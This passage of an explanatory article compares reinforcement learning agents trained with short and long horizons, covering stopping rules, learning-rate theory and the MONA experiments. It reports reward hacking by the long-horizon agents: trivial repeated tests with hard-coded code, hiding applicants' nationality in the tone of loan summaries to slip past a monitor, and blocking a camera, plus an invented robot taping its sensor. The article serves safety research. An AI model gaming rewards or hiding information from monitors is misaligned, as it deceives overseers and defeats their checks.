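# When to stop training: comparing agents trained with short and long horizons at equal steps, equal reward or along whole learning curves

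## What are horizon ablation twins, and what are they meant to show?

Horizon ablation twins are two training runs of one AI model that differ only in their horizon, which is how long after an action a reward can arrive and still be credited to that action. Researchers compare the resulting models' behaviour to find out whether training with the longer horizon has taught one of them to give up reward now for more reward later. In a machine learning ablation, researchers remove or weaken one component of a system and attribute the change in results to that component. The comparison interests AI safety researchers because some ways of cheating in training, such as disabling a sensor before doing the work it checks, take effort first and bring reward only afterwards.

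### Reward, return and the discount factor

The setting is reinforcement learning, in which a program called the agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a numerical score, the reward. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. Training adjusts the policy so that actions that led to high reward become more frequent. An episode is a run of steps from a starting situation to an end, such as one game or one attempt at a programming task.

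Training usually aims to raise the return, which is the current reward plus the rewards that follow it, with later rewards counting for less. The discount factor, written gamma, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay:

return = r₀ + gamma·r₁ + gamma²·r₂ + gamma³·r₃ + …

With gamma at 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives five steps from now counts as 5.9. With gamma at 0, only the immediate reward counts. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper that compares short-sighted training with ordinary training, describes this case as a greedy policy with a horizon of one step.

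The weights in the sum add up to 1/(1 − gamma), which serves as the effective horizon. By this rule of thumb, given by Holme, Rabault and colleagues (2026) in *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine Mode*, an agent with gamma at 0.99 takes roughly the next 100 steps into account. The weights shrink gradually, however. A reward 100 steps away still keeps about 37 per cent of its value, so a large enough reward beyond the horizon can still determine what the agent learns to do.

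### Horizon alone can change the best policy

Two agents facing the same choice with the same rewards can have different best actions if their discount factors differ. Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, show this with a fork in the road. The left branch gives a reward of 10 immediately. The right branch gives 0, then 50, then −50, so its return is 50·gamma − 50·gamma², which exceeds 10 only when gamma is between about 0.28 and 0.72. Below that range, the gain of 50 is discounted too heavily, and above it, the later loss cancels too much of the gain.

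A second fork in the same paper gives the intuitive result. The left branch again gives a reward of 10, and the right branch leads to a large, distant reward. The tabulated values for the right branch fit a reward of 200 delayed by four steps.

| gamma | Left branch (both forks) | Right branch: 0, 50, −50 | Right branch: distant jackpot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 8.0 | 0.32 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 10.5 | 1.62 |
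| 0.5 | 10 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 10.5 | 48.02 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 8.0 | 81.92 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 0 | 200 |

With the jackpot, a longer horizon means more waiting. With the fork that ends in a loss, the result depends on which two values of gamma the experimenter picks. The agent at 0.5 waits, while the agents at 0.2 and 0.8 both take the 10. Comparing 0.2 with 0.5 would therefore suggest that a longer horizon leads to waiting, comparing 0.5 with 0.8 would suggest the opposite, and comparing only 0.2 with 0.8 would suggest that horizon makes no difference.

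A longer horizon does not always bring in more total reward. Farquhar and colleagues construct a three-step problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead collects a total of 91, while an agent that looks two steps ahead takes the other path and ends with −91. Only optimising over the full length of the problem guarantees the best total. In practice, intermediate horizons can also do best. When Samiei and colleagues trained agents to gather 40 scattered rewards on a grid, the best effective horizons were 16 and 32 steps, in a task that allowed 5,000 steps.

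### What the twins share, and how to shorten one twin's horizon

A pair of twins consists of a short twin, trained with a short horizon, and a long twin, trained with a long one. Both start from the same model and train on the same tasks with the same rewards, and every setting other than the horizon stays fixed. Their data still differs, because in reinforcement learning the agent's own actions generate much of the data. After the first few updates, the twins act differently and so collect different experience. This divergence is part of the effect of horizon, and experimenters can't remove it without changing the kind of training.

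The most direct way to shorten the horizon is to lower gamma, which leaves the environment, episodes and rewards unchanged. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, did this in a task where an agent labels handwritten digits and gets its reward immediately. They fixed another setting, lambda, which in many algorithms also gives nearer rewards more of the credit, at 1 so that only gamma controlled the horizon. They define "horizon length" h by gamma = 1 − 2/(h + 1), which makes h about twice the effective horizon for the same gamma. Anyone comparing horizons across papers has to check which convention each uses.

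Lowering gamma does not always change an agent's behaviour. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) tested a planning agent in one environment, changing only gamma, in increments of 0.1. Up to 0.4, the agent followed the short-sighted policy exactly, for a total reward of 792. From 0.6 upwards, it followed the far-sighted policy and earned 33,000. At 0.5, it wavered between the two. Twins at 0.6 and 0.9 would have behaved alike there, so the two horizons have to fall on either side of the point where the delayed payoff becomes worthwhile.

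Another method is to let the agent play through the whole episode, then split the record into pieces and treat the end of each piece as the end of the episode. Farquhar and colleagues split their records into single steps, which has the same effect as setting gamma to 0. Pieces of several steps cut off future rewards abruptly, whereas gamma discounts them gradually, but the cutoff is uneven. In a ten-step piece, the first action gets credit for ten rewards and the last for only one. A sliding window avoids this by giving every action the same number of future steps. Even with a sliding window, Farquhar and colleagues point out, rewards beyond an action's window can influence it indirectly, because they shape later actions inside the window, and those actions affect what the earlier one earns.

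Shortening the episode looks similar but is a less clean ablation. An agent trained in 20-step episodes never meets the situations that arise at step 50, so if it later behaves differently from an agent trained in long episodes, the cause could be short-sightedness, unfamiliarity with those later situations, or both. A nearby deadline can also create new behaviour. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated one-legged robot to move forward in 300-step episodes. When the robot's input included the time remaining, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end, a "photo finish" that gains distance but would end in a fall if the episode continued.

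Episode length does not determine the horizon. In another test by Pardo and colleagues, agents on a small grid could reach a goal worth 50 or a goal worth 20, with a penalty of 1 per move, and episodes ended after three steps. All the agents used a gamma of 0.99, but they learned three different policies. An agent with no information about time headed for the nearest goal even when it could not arrive before the end. An agent that was given the time remaining headed for the nearest goal only when it could arrive in time, and otherwise stood still. The last agent went for the more valuable goal, because its training treated the time limit as an interruption and added an estimate of the reward still to come. With such an estimate, agents can learn over a very long horizon even from short episodes. Likewise, cutting an episode into sub-episodes does not shorten the horizon if the training code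 adds an estimate of future reward at each cut.

When an experimenter varies the length of training episodes, testing every agent over the same number of steps removes one source of confusion. *Completion vs Optimality* (2026) reports policies trained on episodes of 13, 20, 30 and 49 steps, with ten random seeds for each length and the other settings fixed, and tests them all over 49 steps. At every training length, six to eight of the ten seeds settled into the same inferior strategy. The test length was the same for all of them, so it cannot explain the agreement. If the policies had differed, however, the result would not have shown whether the agents trained on short episodes were short-sighted or just performed badly in later steps that they had never seen in training.

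### The claim and its rival

In an invented example, a cleaning robot earns reward whenever its dust sensor reads "clean". Wrapping the sensor in tape takes four steps that earn no reward, but the sensor then reads "clean" for the rest of the episode. After training, the long twin wraps its sensor in 40 per cent of episodes and the short twin in 5 per cent. Wrapping the sensor is the target behaviour, meaning the one whose rate the experimenter compares. It is also a delayed-payoff strategy, because it gives up reward now for more later.

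The claim under test is that the long twin tampers more often because its training rewarded patience. Patience here means a tendency to follow strategies with delayed payoffs because training rewarded them, as distinct from general skill. The rival explanation is that the long twin went further in training, whether measured by updates, skill gained or distance from the starting model. If so, a short twin that went equally far would also tamper, perhaps because it would find a quicker way to cover the sensor, or because its short horizon still spans the four steps.

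The rival explanation deserves to be taken seriously. Farquhar and colleagues observe that when the reward differs from what the designer wanted, the highest-return policies tend to depart from what the designer wanted too, especially as learning improves. That observation doesn't depend on a long horizon.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes between incentives that are present, revealed and pursued. An incentive is present if the behaviour would raise performance, revealed to a learner if that learner would pick up the behaviour more often than chance given enough capacity and training, and pursued if the learner actually behaves that way. The claim about patience is that a long horizon reveals an incentive that a short horizon hides. But an experiment can only measure whether a learner pursues an incentive, and a learner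 may fail to pursue a revealed incentive because it has had too little training. A low rate of tampering in either twin is therefore ambiguous until we know how well trained that twin is.

To reduce the ambiguity, Krueger and colleagues built a test so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive revealed to it. The agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next step's reward by one point, so it is worthwhile only when gamma exceeds 0.5. With gamma set to 0, simple policy-gradient learners almost never learned to cooperate, as expected. But Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value, settled on cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs at the same setting.

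This happened because the agent mostly repeats its last move. Its experience of cooperating therefore comes largely from steps that follow cooperation, where the reward is 0. Its experience of defecting comes largely from steps that follow defection, where the reward is −½. As a result, cooperation looks about as good as defection even to a learner that counts only the present reward. A short twin with gamma at 0 may therefore act as if it were patient, so it is worth testing the short twin this way before relying on it as the short-sighted half of the pair.

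### Three places to stop

Experimenters can compare the twins in three usual ways. The equal-steps rule stops both after the same amount of training. The equal-reward rule stops each twin when it first reaches the same task reward, which is the reward recorded in training and may include reward gained by cheating. A whole-curve comparison compares the twins at every saved checkpoint. Few experiments have used such pairs, and none appears to have applied all three comparisons to the same pair, so much of the argument for any one of them rests on theory, invented cases and practice in related fields.

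The choice matters much more if the twins learn at different speeds, and there are reasons to expect that they do. With a longer horizon, more actions could be credited for each reward, which makes learning harder, as Holme and colleagues note. But a horizon that is too short can also hold an agent back. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) found that performance tended to drop when the effective horizon was shorter than the episode, and attributes this to the agent almost ignoring rewards beyond that horizon. So which twin learns more slowly depends on the task.

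Suppose the long twin in the cleaning robot example learns more slowly. After 1,000 updates, the short twin has a task reward of 80 and the long twin only 40, and each wraps its sensor in 5 per cent of episodes. The long twin needs 3,000 updates to reach 80, and by then it wraps its sensor in 40 per cent of episodes. If an experimenter stops both at 1,000 updates, they tamper equally often, but the long twin may not yet have learned enough to tamper. Stopping each at a reward of 80 gives a gap of 35 percentage points, but the long twin has then had three times as many updates.

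## What have experiments with short- and long-horizon twins found?

In the experiment closest to the cleaning robot example, Farquhar and colleagues trained twins on three tasks and found a large difference between them. In each task, the agent trained with the long horizon learned to cheat over several steps, and the agent trained with a one-step horizon did not. In one task, however, the two agents probably trained on different rewards as well as different horizons. In two other experiments, a longer horizon made little difference to what agents learned.

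### One-step training with approval

Farquhar and colleagues call their method MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. A one-step horizon normally gives the agent no reason to prepare for later steps, so MONA adds a second reward, called approval, based on an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer can be a person, a language model or a formula, but it has to judge the action without seeing its results. The agent can still learn to prepare, as long as the preparation looks useful to the overseer. A cleaning robot trained this way would learn to tape over its sensor only if the overseer judged that doing so would help it clean.

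The MONA agent is the short twin. The long twin is trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and its horizon covers the whole episode. In the two tasks that use language models, both twins receive the same rewards, including the part that serves as approval, so only the horizon differs. Training in both tasks starts from Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, and each episode has two steps. A step is a whole written reply of up to 4,096 tokens (pieces of words), so even the short twin can learn to plan within a reply. These experiments compare a horizon of one reply with a horizon of two and can't show what happens over dozens of steps.

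### Test-driven development

In the first task, the agent reads a programming problem and writes ten tests, each with an input and the expected output, then writes the code in its second reply. A separate, unchanging copy of Gemini scores the tests for validity and correctness, but it isn't told to check whether they cover the whole problem. The code is scored from 0 to 1 on the share of the agent's own tests it passes, minus 0.002 for each character of code.

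In training, the test-quality score has a tenth of the weight of the code score. Losing all of it would lower the agent's reward by 0.1, while the length penalty on typical code ranges from 0.2 to 1. An agent that writes trivial tests can therefore earn more reward overall by passing them with very short code. Only the long twin's training counts that later gain toward the reward for writing the tests, since the short twin's tests are rewarded only for their own score.

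Gemini could already solve most problems of this kind, so Farquhar and colleagues told it in the prompt that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions. This left room for improvement during training, though they believe it also affected what the agents tried. They trained each twin ten times with different random seeds.

At first, both twins wrote narrow but mostly correct tests and made obvious coding mistakes, such as returning the larger of two numbers when the problem required the smaller. After about 300 to 400 training steps, both made fewer such mistakes, but the long twin's tests were already narrower than the short twin's. One problem was to capitalise the first and last letter of every word in a string. The long twin tested its code only on single words and an empty string, while the short twin also tested whole phrases, single letters and a string containing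 only a space.

By about 500 steps, the long twin was cheating. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times with an already sorted list, then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. Later in training, it settled on repeating one test and returning a constant. The short twin sorted the list properly and kept improving.

The long twin earned the higher return in training, but the short twin did much better on high-quality tests that the agents had not written. Farquhar and colleagues describe the long twin's higher return as more or less true by definition, because only the long twin trains to maximise total reward.

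The period from about 300 to 400 steps is the most useful for separating patience from stronger optimisation, because both twins had become better programmers and neither was cheating openly. If they were equally skilled then, skill alone would be unlikely to explain the long twin's narrower tests. However, the observation comes from reading transcripts, and Farquhar and colleagues did not select checkpoints of equal skill to test it.

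Filan (2025), interviewing the paper's co-author David Lindner on the AXRP podcast, questioned why the short twin behaved well. If the judge looks only at correctness, easy tests earn as much as thorough ones, so which kind the short twin writes depends on what the starting model tends to write. Lindner replied that the judge probably favoured thorough tests a little, despite its instructions, and that this was probably the main reason the short twin did not write trivial ones. The team did not try a version that rewarded only correctness. He also pointed out that both twins had the same judge, so its preference can't by itself explain why they differed. That seems right, but the size of the difference may still depend on the judge. If the judge had not favoured thorough tests, the short twin might have drifted towards easy ones.

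Lindner described another form of cheating, in which the code contains a special case for each test input and returns the expected answer. This takes only one step, and the length penalty is meant to discourage it. He said it was still more common in the ordinary agent, but didn't say why. Patience alone doesn't easily explain the difference, because the code is the last step of the episode. No reward comes after it, so training credits the code in the same way for both twins.

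A longer horizon could still have caused the extra special-casing indirectly, by leading to narrower tests, which are easier to cover with special cases. Or the long twin may have become more inclined to exploit its reward in general, as the rival explanation predicts. Giving both twins the same fixed tests and counting the special cases would help distinguish these possibilities, but Farquhar and colleagues report no such experiment.

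### Loan applications

In the second task, the agent summarises a loan application and then decides whether to accept it based only on that summary. A monitor, also a copy of Gemini, penalises summaries that mention or hint at the applicant's nationality. The reward for the decision is 1 if it matches the label in the data and −1 if it doesn't.

Farquhar and colleagues generated the data so that nationality would be a tempting shortcut. They first labelled applicants with more income than expenses as "accept" and the rest as "reject". They then reversed 30 per cent of the labels, chosen at random, and made every applicant with an "accept" label Welsh and every applicant with a "reject" label English. Nationality therefore predicts the label perfectly, while income and expenses predict it 70 per cent of the time. An agent that does not use nationality can earn at most

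0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

on average. Any agent that reliably earns more must be getting information about nationality from somewhere.

Over five seeds for each twin, the short twin reached a reward of roughly 0.4 and the long twin earned more. The monitor hardly ever penalised either. To check where the long twin's extra reward came from, Farquhar and colleagues swapped only the nationality in each application. The long twin's score fell sharply, while the short twin's stayed about the same.

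The long-horizon twin conveyed applicants' nationality through the tone of its summaries. In one pair of applications that differed only in nationality, both listed an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113. The twin presented the Welsh applicant's finances favourably but warned that the English applicant had very little money left over.

The short twin's score also shows that it had learned the honest version of the task about as well as possible, so it did not avoid using nationality merely because it had failed to learn the task.

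#### Did the cheating need two coordinated steps?

An agent could slant its summaries so that almost any reader would make the decision it wanted. Or it could develop a private code, in which the summary carries a signal that only the agent has learned to read. To tell these apart, Farquhar and colleagues gave the agent's summaries to a frozen copy of Gemini, meaning one that received no further training, and let it make the decisions. They then calculated what they call the learned decision advantage:

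(agent's reward − frozen model's reward) / agent's reward

If the agent earns 0.4 and the frozen model earns 0.2 from the same summaries, the advantage is 50 per cent. A low advantage means that the untrained frozen model does almost as well as the agent, so the agent's own decisions add little.

The long twin's advantage started low and rose gradually, coming close to the short twin's value of about 50 per cent towards the end of training. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the long twin first learned to slant its summaries in a way that already worked on the original model, and later found a better strategy that relied on having learned to read its own signals. A high advantage is not in itself a sign of cheating. The short twin had one because it wrote neutral summaries and learned to make good decisions from them.

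So an experimenter who stopped training the long twin early would have found a different kind of cheating from one who stopped late. Farquhar and colleagues call the early strategy a "single-step" hack, because it needs little coordination between the summary and the decision. But it still depends on the longer horizon, because slanting the summary brings reward only when the decision is rewarded, and the short twin's training gives the summary no credit for that later reward.

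Another experiment on the same task supports this reading. Farquhar and colleagues kept the one-step horizon but had a frozen model make a decision from each summary, and used the reward for that decision as the approval for the summary. The agent again learned to convey nationality. The reward for each step now included the result of the next one. Experimenters who build a short twin therefore have to check that the immediate reward does not include later outcomes.

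The monitor mattered less than its role in the design suggests. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so that mentioning nationality earned a bonus. The long twin still avoided mentioning nationality and conveyed it through tone. They think the starting model already tended not to mention nationality, and that this shaped which strategies the agent tried. Two pairs of twins with the same horizons could therefore give different results if they started from different models.

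### Camera Dropbox

In the third task, the agent pushes boxes into a hole on a small grid. Each box in the hole adds 1 to the reward, and each move subtracts 0.01. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the agent is supposed to deliver only one box. But the agent can first block the camera with a box and then push both boxes into the hole. Episodes last up to 50 moves, so the cheating strategy can take many more steps than in the language-model tasks.

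Farquhar and colleagues trained neural networks on this task with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a widely used training algorithm, and ran ten trials for each method. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the final rates. The ordinary agent cheated in 91.5 per cent of episodes and did the task as intended in 7.7 per cent. The MONA agent cheated in 0.0 per cent and did the task as intended in 99.9 per cent. Heath took these figures from data the original team released, so they confirm the team's findings but are not an independent replication.

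Horizon alone may not have caused this difference. Farquhar and colleagues say that they used the same supervision for both agents in all three tasks. For Camera Dropbox, though, they say that the approval reward is added in the processing that turns ordinary training into MONA. Heath likewise says that the ordinary agent optimised the reward from the environment and that only the MONA agent received approval. If that is correct, the two agents differed in both horizon and reward.

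The approval was also unusually informative. Farquhar and colleagues worked out the best policy for delivering exactly one box, calculated how much future reward that policy would collect from each situation, and used the result as approval. This guided the MONA agent towards the intended solution at every move, which may explain some of the drop from 91.5 per cent to zero.

Giving the ordinary agent the same approval would not make the comparison fair. Just before the box goes in, the approval is worth nearly 1 per move, so an agent that adds up its rewards over the whole episode could collect far more by waiting there for dozens of moves than by finishing the task. Giving approval only for the change in value from one move to the next would remove this reason to wait. Removing approval from the MONA agent causes a different problem. In related tests with an exact planning method, agents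 without approval needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all.

### When a longer horizon made little difference

Farquhar and colleagues also report an unsuccessful experiment. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, each with a private value for the item. The winner earned the difference between its value and the price. Each agent was guaranteed to have the higher value in half the auctions, so both could have gained by taking turns winning at a very low price.

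The short-horizon agents learned from one auction at a time and settled into bidding up to their limits, as expected. The long-horizon agents learned from the whole series and ended up doing the same. Along the way they tried to cooperate, for instance by hinting at their limits in messages or hiding them in their opening bids, and their rewards rose when they did, but the cooperation did not last. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that the training was too difficult, because two agents were learning at once and the episodes were much longer. They regard the result as inconclusive. The experiment does show that a long horizon can make a strategy profitable without the agent learning to keep to it.

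*Completion vs Optimality* reports a more systematic null result, using four training horizons. The agent plays a bricklayer over a 49-year career and decides each year how hard to work. Hard work earns more at first but damages the knee, which eventually reduces what the agent can earn, so the benefit of holding back early comes later in the career. The best plan, calculated exactly, was steady, low effort, which left the knee cartilage at 0.794 on a scale from 0 to 1.

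Most of the trained agents instead started at maximum effort and gradually slowed down, reaching 0.22 of full effort by age 60 and finishing with a cartilage score of about 0.523. This schedule was almost the same at all four horizons, and the average final scores agreed to within about 0.001, so training on the full career made these agents no more patient than training on the first 13 years.

The proposed explanation is that the agents settled on hard work too early in training. When the knee is undamaged, hard work brings an obvious gain and no visible harm, so the first updates increase effort. In the runs with the full 49-year horizon, eight of the ten agents had reached maximum effort for the first year of the career within 10,000 training steps, about 1 per cent of the total. The other two had not, and they were the ones that avoided this strategy. This explanation accounts for the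 high effort at the start of the career. It is less clear why agents trained on only 13 years would also match the others in the following 36, which were not part of their training.

The matching schedules also describe only the largest group among the ten runs at each horizon. A longer horizon could still have changed how often agents switched to a different strategy, and ten runs are too few to detect a moderate change. With eight of ten runs in the largest group, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true share is 44 to 97 per cent.

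A second simulation in the same paper, of a basketball player's career, gives some reason to suspect such a change. The main group of runs finished with nearly identical scores at horizons of 7, 10 and 20 seasons, and slightly better scores at 15. But the share of runs in that group fell at the longer horizons, to four out of ten at 20 seasons.

In one version of the bricklayer simulation, agents trained with a longer horizon did worse. The agent in this version also chose how to divide its time between activities, and its career ended if it did too little of its main job. Some agents trained on careers that continued past that point, with a penalty for each year they neglected the job. When tested under the normal rules, their careers ended at an average age of 24.7, compared with 27.8 for agents whose training careers had ended at the usual point. The penalty and the training method also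 differed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the longer horizon.

### Where the experiments stopped training

| Task | Horizons compared | Runs per horizon | Length of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-driven development | 1 and 2 replies | 10 | Total not stated; transcripts compared at the same number of steps |
| Loan applications | 1 and 2 replies | 5 | Total not stated; results followed over training |
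| Camera Dropbox with PPO | 1 move and the full episode of up to 50 | 10 | About 1 million steps |
| Bricklayer career | 13, 20, 30 and 49 years | 10 | 20,000 steps for each year of the horizon |

None of these experiments has a stated reason for its stopping point. Farquhar and colleagues say they chose settings so that both methods worked, without tuning them towards a particular result, but they give no rule for ending the runs. They did track the agents' behaviour through training, which is how they found the changes in the long twin's cheating.

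The bricklayer experiment trained every agent for 20,000 simulated careers rather than an equal number of steps, so agents with the 13-year horizon trained for 260,000 steps and agents with the 49-year horizon for 980,000. The unequal training probably did not cause the null result, because the main group in the 49-year runs had settled into its strategy after about 100,000 steps, well before even the shortest runs ended. The stopping point mattered more in test-driven development, where the long twin was writing somewhat narrow tests at 350 steps and cheating outright at 500.

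## Why do the two twins learn at different rates?

The horizon affects how noisy and informative the training signal is and which strategies it favours. With a longer horizon, each action gets credit for more rewards that it did not cause, and errors in predicting future reward can build up. With a shorter horizon, the one reward that matters may come too late to count. Which twin learns more slowly depends on the task, the training algorithm and the amount of data.

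### Noise from rewards that an action did not cause

The clearest demonstration is an older digit-labelling experiment that Hilton and colleagues published in 2023. At each step the agent sees a random handwritten digit and earns 1 for the right label or 0 for a wrong one. Its label has no effect on which digit comes next, so looking ahead can't help, and the best policy is the same at every horizon. Any difference between twins trained with different horizons must therefore come from the training process, so the task would be a useful placebo test.

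Suppose the agent labels a 7 as a 1 and then gets the next ten digits right. The wrong label earns nothing when gamma is 0, but with a long horizon it gets credit for ten later successes it did not cause. The algorithm subtracts a predicted return, which removes the average effect of later rewards but not their random variation. This variation averages out over many examples, but it makes each update less accurate.

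Training estimates the policy gradient, the direction in which to move the model's parameters, from a batch of recent steps. Hilton and colleagues worked out roughly how much that estimate varies from batch to batch:

variance of the policy gradient ≈ Σ + Π·(h + 1/h − 2)

Here h is their horizon length, with gamma = 1 − 2/(h + 1). Σ is the variance of the gradient when only the immediate reward counts, which arises because each batch contains different digits and guesses. Π measures how strongly chance variation in later rewards disturbs the gradient. Neither depends on h. Both are matrices because a model has many parameters, but the formula works the same way for a single parameter.

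The bracket comes from adding up the variances of the later rewards. A reward k steps away has a weight of gamma^k, so it contributes gamma^(2k) times the variance of one reward. The steps are independent, so these contributions add up to gamma²/(1 − gamma²) times that variance. Writing gamma in terms of h turns the fraction into (h + 1/h − 2)/4, and the factor of 1/4 is included in Π.

At h = 1, the bracket is 0 because each label gets credit only for its own reward. At large h, the 1/h term is negligible and the variance grows almost linearly with h. The last column of this table assumes, for illustration, that Π is a tenth of Σ.

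| h | gamma | h + 1/h − 2 | Variance compared with h = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 16 | 0.882 | 14.1 | 2.4 times |
| 256 | 0.992 | 254 | 26 times |

A larger batch can exactly offset the extra noise. Averaging over 26 times as many independent samples divides the variance by 26, so in this example a run at h = 256 would need batches 26 times larger to make its updates as accurate as those at h = 1. Experimenters could match the accuracy of two twins' updates this way, but the h = 256 twin would then use 26 times as many samples for the same number of updates.

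The theory therefore predicts that the number of steps needed to reach a given skill level is a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to the horizon. To test this, Hilton and colleagues trained agents at horizons from 1 to 256, for about 34 million steps each, and recorded how many steps each agent took to bring its failure rate down to 1 per cent. That number increased almost linearly with the horizon. The slope and the fixed amount should both depend on the model and the chosen skill level, so no single factor converts a short twin's progress into a long twin's. For example, a long twin may need three times as many steps as a short one to reach 90 per cent accuracy, but a different multiple to reach 99 per cent.

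The fit was worse for larger models and for short horizons. At the shortest horizons, agents even needed fewer steps as the horizon grew. Hilton and colleagues suspect that other settings caused this, perhaps a poor schedule for the learning rate, which controls the size of updates. Alternatively, rescaling the rewards may have indirectly weakened the parts of training that limit policy changes and encourage exploration.

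Twins could have the same problem, because the same settings may not suit both horizons equally well. Even in this simple task, Hilton and colleagues started longer-horizon runs with larger batches, scaling the initial batch size in proportion to the square root of h, because starting with too small a batch could make training unstable, sometimes permanently.

The formula also assumes that the steps are independent. In most tasks, actions affect what happens later, so some of the later reward is useful information about the action. The digit task also doesn't require exploration. Hilton and colleagues speculate that in other tasks, the delay that matters is between the actions the agent is currently learning and the reward, and that gamma only sets an upper limit on this delay. The delay may grow during training as the agent moves on to skills with slower feedback. If so, the difference in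 how fast the twins learn would also change.

Noise also grows with the horizon in tasks where the steps depend on each other. In *Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks*, Li, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2022) ran partly trained policies 20 times from the same starting situation in simulated robot tasks lasting up to 2,000 steps. The variance of the return rose drastically with the number of steps counted when gamma was 1, but stayed fairly low when gamma was 0.99.

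### Errors that build up in value estimates

Many algorithms reduce this noise by learning to predict the return instead of adding up a long series of actual rewards. In temporal-difference learning, the algorithm moves its estimate of the current situation's value towards the next reward plus gamma times its estimate for the next situation. If the second estimate is wrong, part of the error carries over to the first, and then to the estimate for the step before. If every step added an error of the same size in the same direction, the total would approach 1/(1 − gamma) times that error, which is 10 times at a gamma of 0.9 and 100 times at 0.99.

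Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested this with a simulated combination lock. The lock has a row of states, each with two actions. The correct action moves the agent forward one state, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. The agent gets a reward of -1 for every step until it reaches the end, so it has to learn the whole sequence. The agents learned offline, from a fixed set of recorded steps, so exploration did not differ between them.

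Park and colleagues compared two versions of DQN, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action. One version updated each estimate from the next step, while the other added up 64 actual rewards before using an estimate. Both used a gamma of 1 and had the same correct values. On a lock with 4,096 states, information from the end has to pass through about 4,096 updates in the one-step version but only 64 in the other.

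As Park and colleagues lengthened the lock from 256 to 4,096 states, the one-step version's performance fell faster than the other version's. Both versions matched their training targets about equally well, but the one-step version's estimates were much further from the true values, especially far from the end of the lock. Larger networks, smaller updates and slower changes to the training targets helped little or not at all. A low training error therefore doesn't mean that a long twin has caught up with the short one, because its value estimates can still be badly wrong.

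The same problem appeared in much larger experiments. Park and colleagues trained agents on four difficult robot tasks, using up to a billion recorded steps per task, about 1,000 times the usual amount. Four standard methods all failed completely on the hardest task, moving eight cubes. Making one method's networks up to 35 times larger, to 591 million parameters, did not solve the problem. Adding up several actual rewards before each estimate improved that method substantially on many of the tasks, without enlarging its networks.

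Their "horizon reduction" differs from shortening a twin's horizon. Adding up more actual rewards means errors pass through fewer estimates, but distant rewards count just as much as before. The improvement suggests that some of the slowness of long-horizon training comes from the algorithm and not from the long horizon itself. Accumulated error was not the only obstacle, since on other tasks the gains came from splitting the policy into one part that chooses intermediate goals and another that reaches them.

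Training on distant goals can also make an agent worse at reaching nearby ones. In *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026) trained simulated robots to reach goals at various distances, then tested them with a planner that always supplied the best nearby goal. Robots trained by imitation did much worse on this test if their training goals had been further away. Robots trained by reinforcement learning showed the same effect, but it was milder.

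Zhou and colleagues attribute this to distant goals giving less information about what to do now. A robot that has to rearrange three objects may be able to move them in any of six orders, so the final arrangement does not determine which object to move first. Their experiments varied the distance to the goal rather than the time over which reward counts, so they are only indirect evidence about twins. But if the same effect occurs in twins, a long twin could be worse at short tasks even after it has finished learning.

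### Short horizons as protection against overfitting

With limited data, a short horizon can also lead to a better final policy. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, explain this as a form of regularisation, which means restricting a model so that it does not fit chance patterns in its data. For a basic form of temporal-difference learning, they proved that lowering gamma has exactly the same effect as keeping gamma high and adding this penalty:

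penalty = (high gamma − low gamma)/(2 × low gamma) × (estimated value)²

The equivalence also requires rescaling the rewards and the size of the updates. Lowering gamma from 0.99 to 0.9 adds a penalty of 0.05 times the squared value estimate, and lowering it to 0.5 raises that multiplier to 0.49. Training therefore discourages large value estimates more strongly when the horizon is shorter. An experimenter who lowers gamma in such an algorithm also adds regularisation.

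Amit and colleagues tested the effect on simulated robots, with at most 200,000 steps of training and 20 random seeds per setting. They scored the final policies on total undiscounted reward, which might be expected to favour a long horizon. At 200,000 steps, the best gamma was around 0.99. With less training data, lower values, which give later rewards less weight, generally scored higher. The results varied widely between robots. In separate tests on small grids, the benefit of a lower gamma was smaller when the data covered some situations much more than others.

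*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (2015), by Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, showed a similar effect in agents that learn a model of their environment and plan with it. If the model comes from limited data, planning over a shorter horizon can produce a better policy than planning over the true horizon. According to *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018), this is because fewer policies could be the best one when gamma is low, so there are fewer ways for errors in the model to lead to a bad choice. The same paper reports that Jiang and colleagues found intermediate values of gamma most successful, and that the best value rose as more data made the model more accurate.

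If the best gamma also rises during a single training run, the short twin could be ahead early and the long twin could overtake it later. Which twin was ahead would then depend on when the experimenter stopped training. This is an extrapolation, because these experiments compared separate runs or datasets of different sizes and did not follow one pair of twins through training.

### When the short twin has too little to learn from

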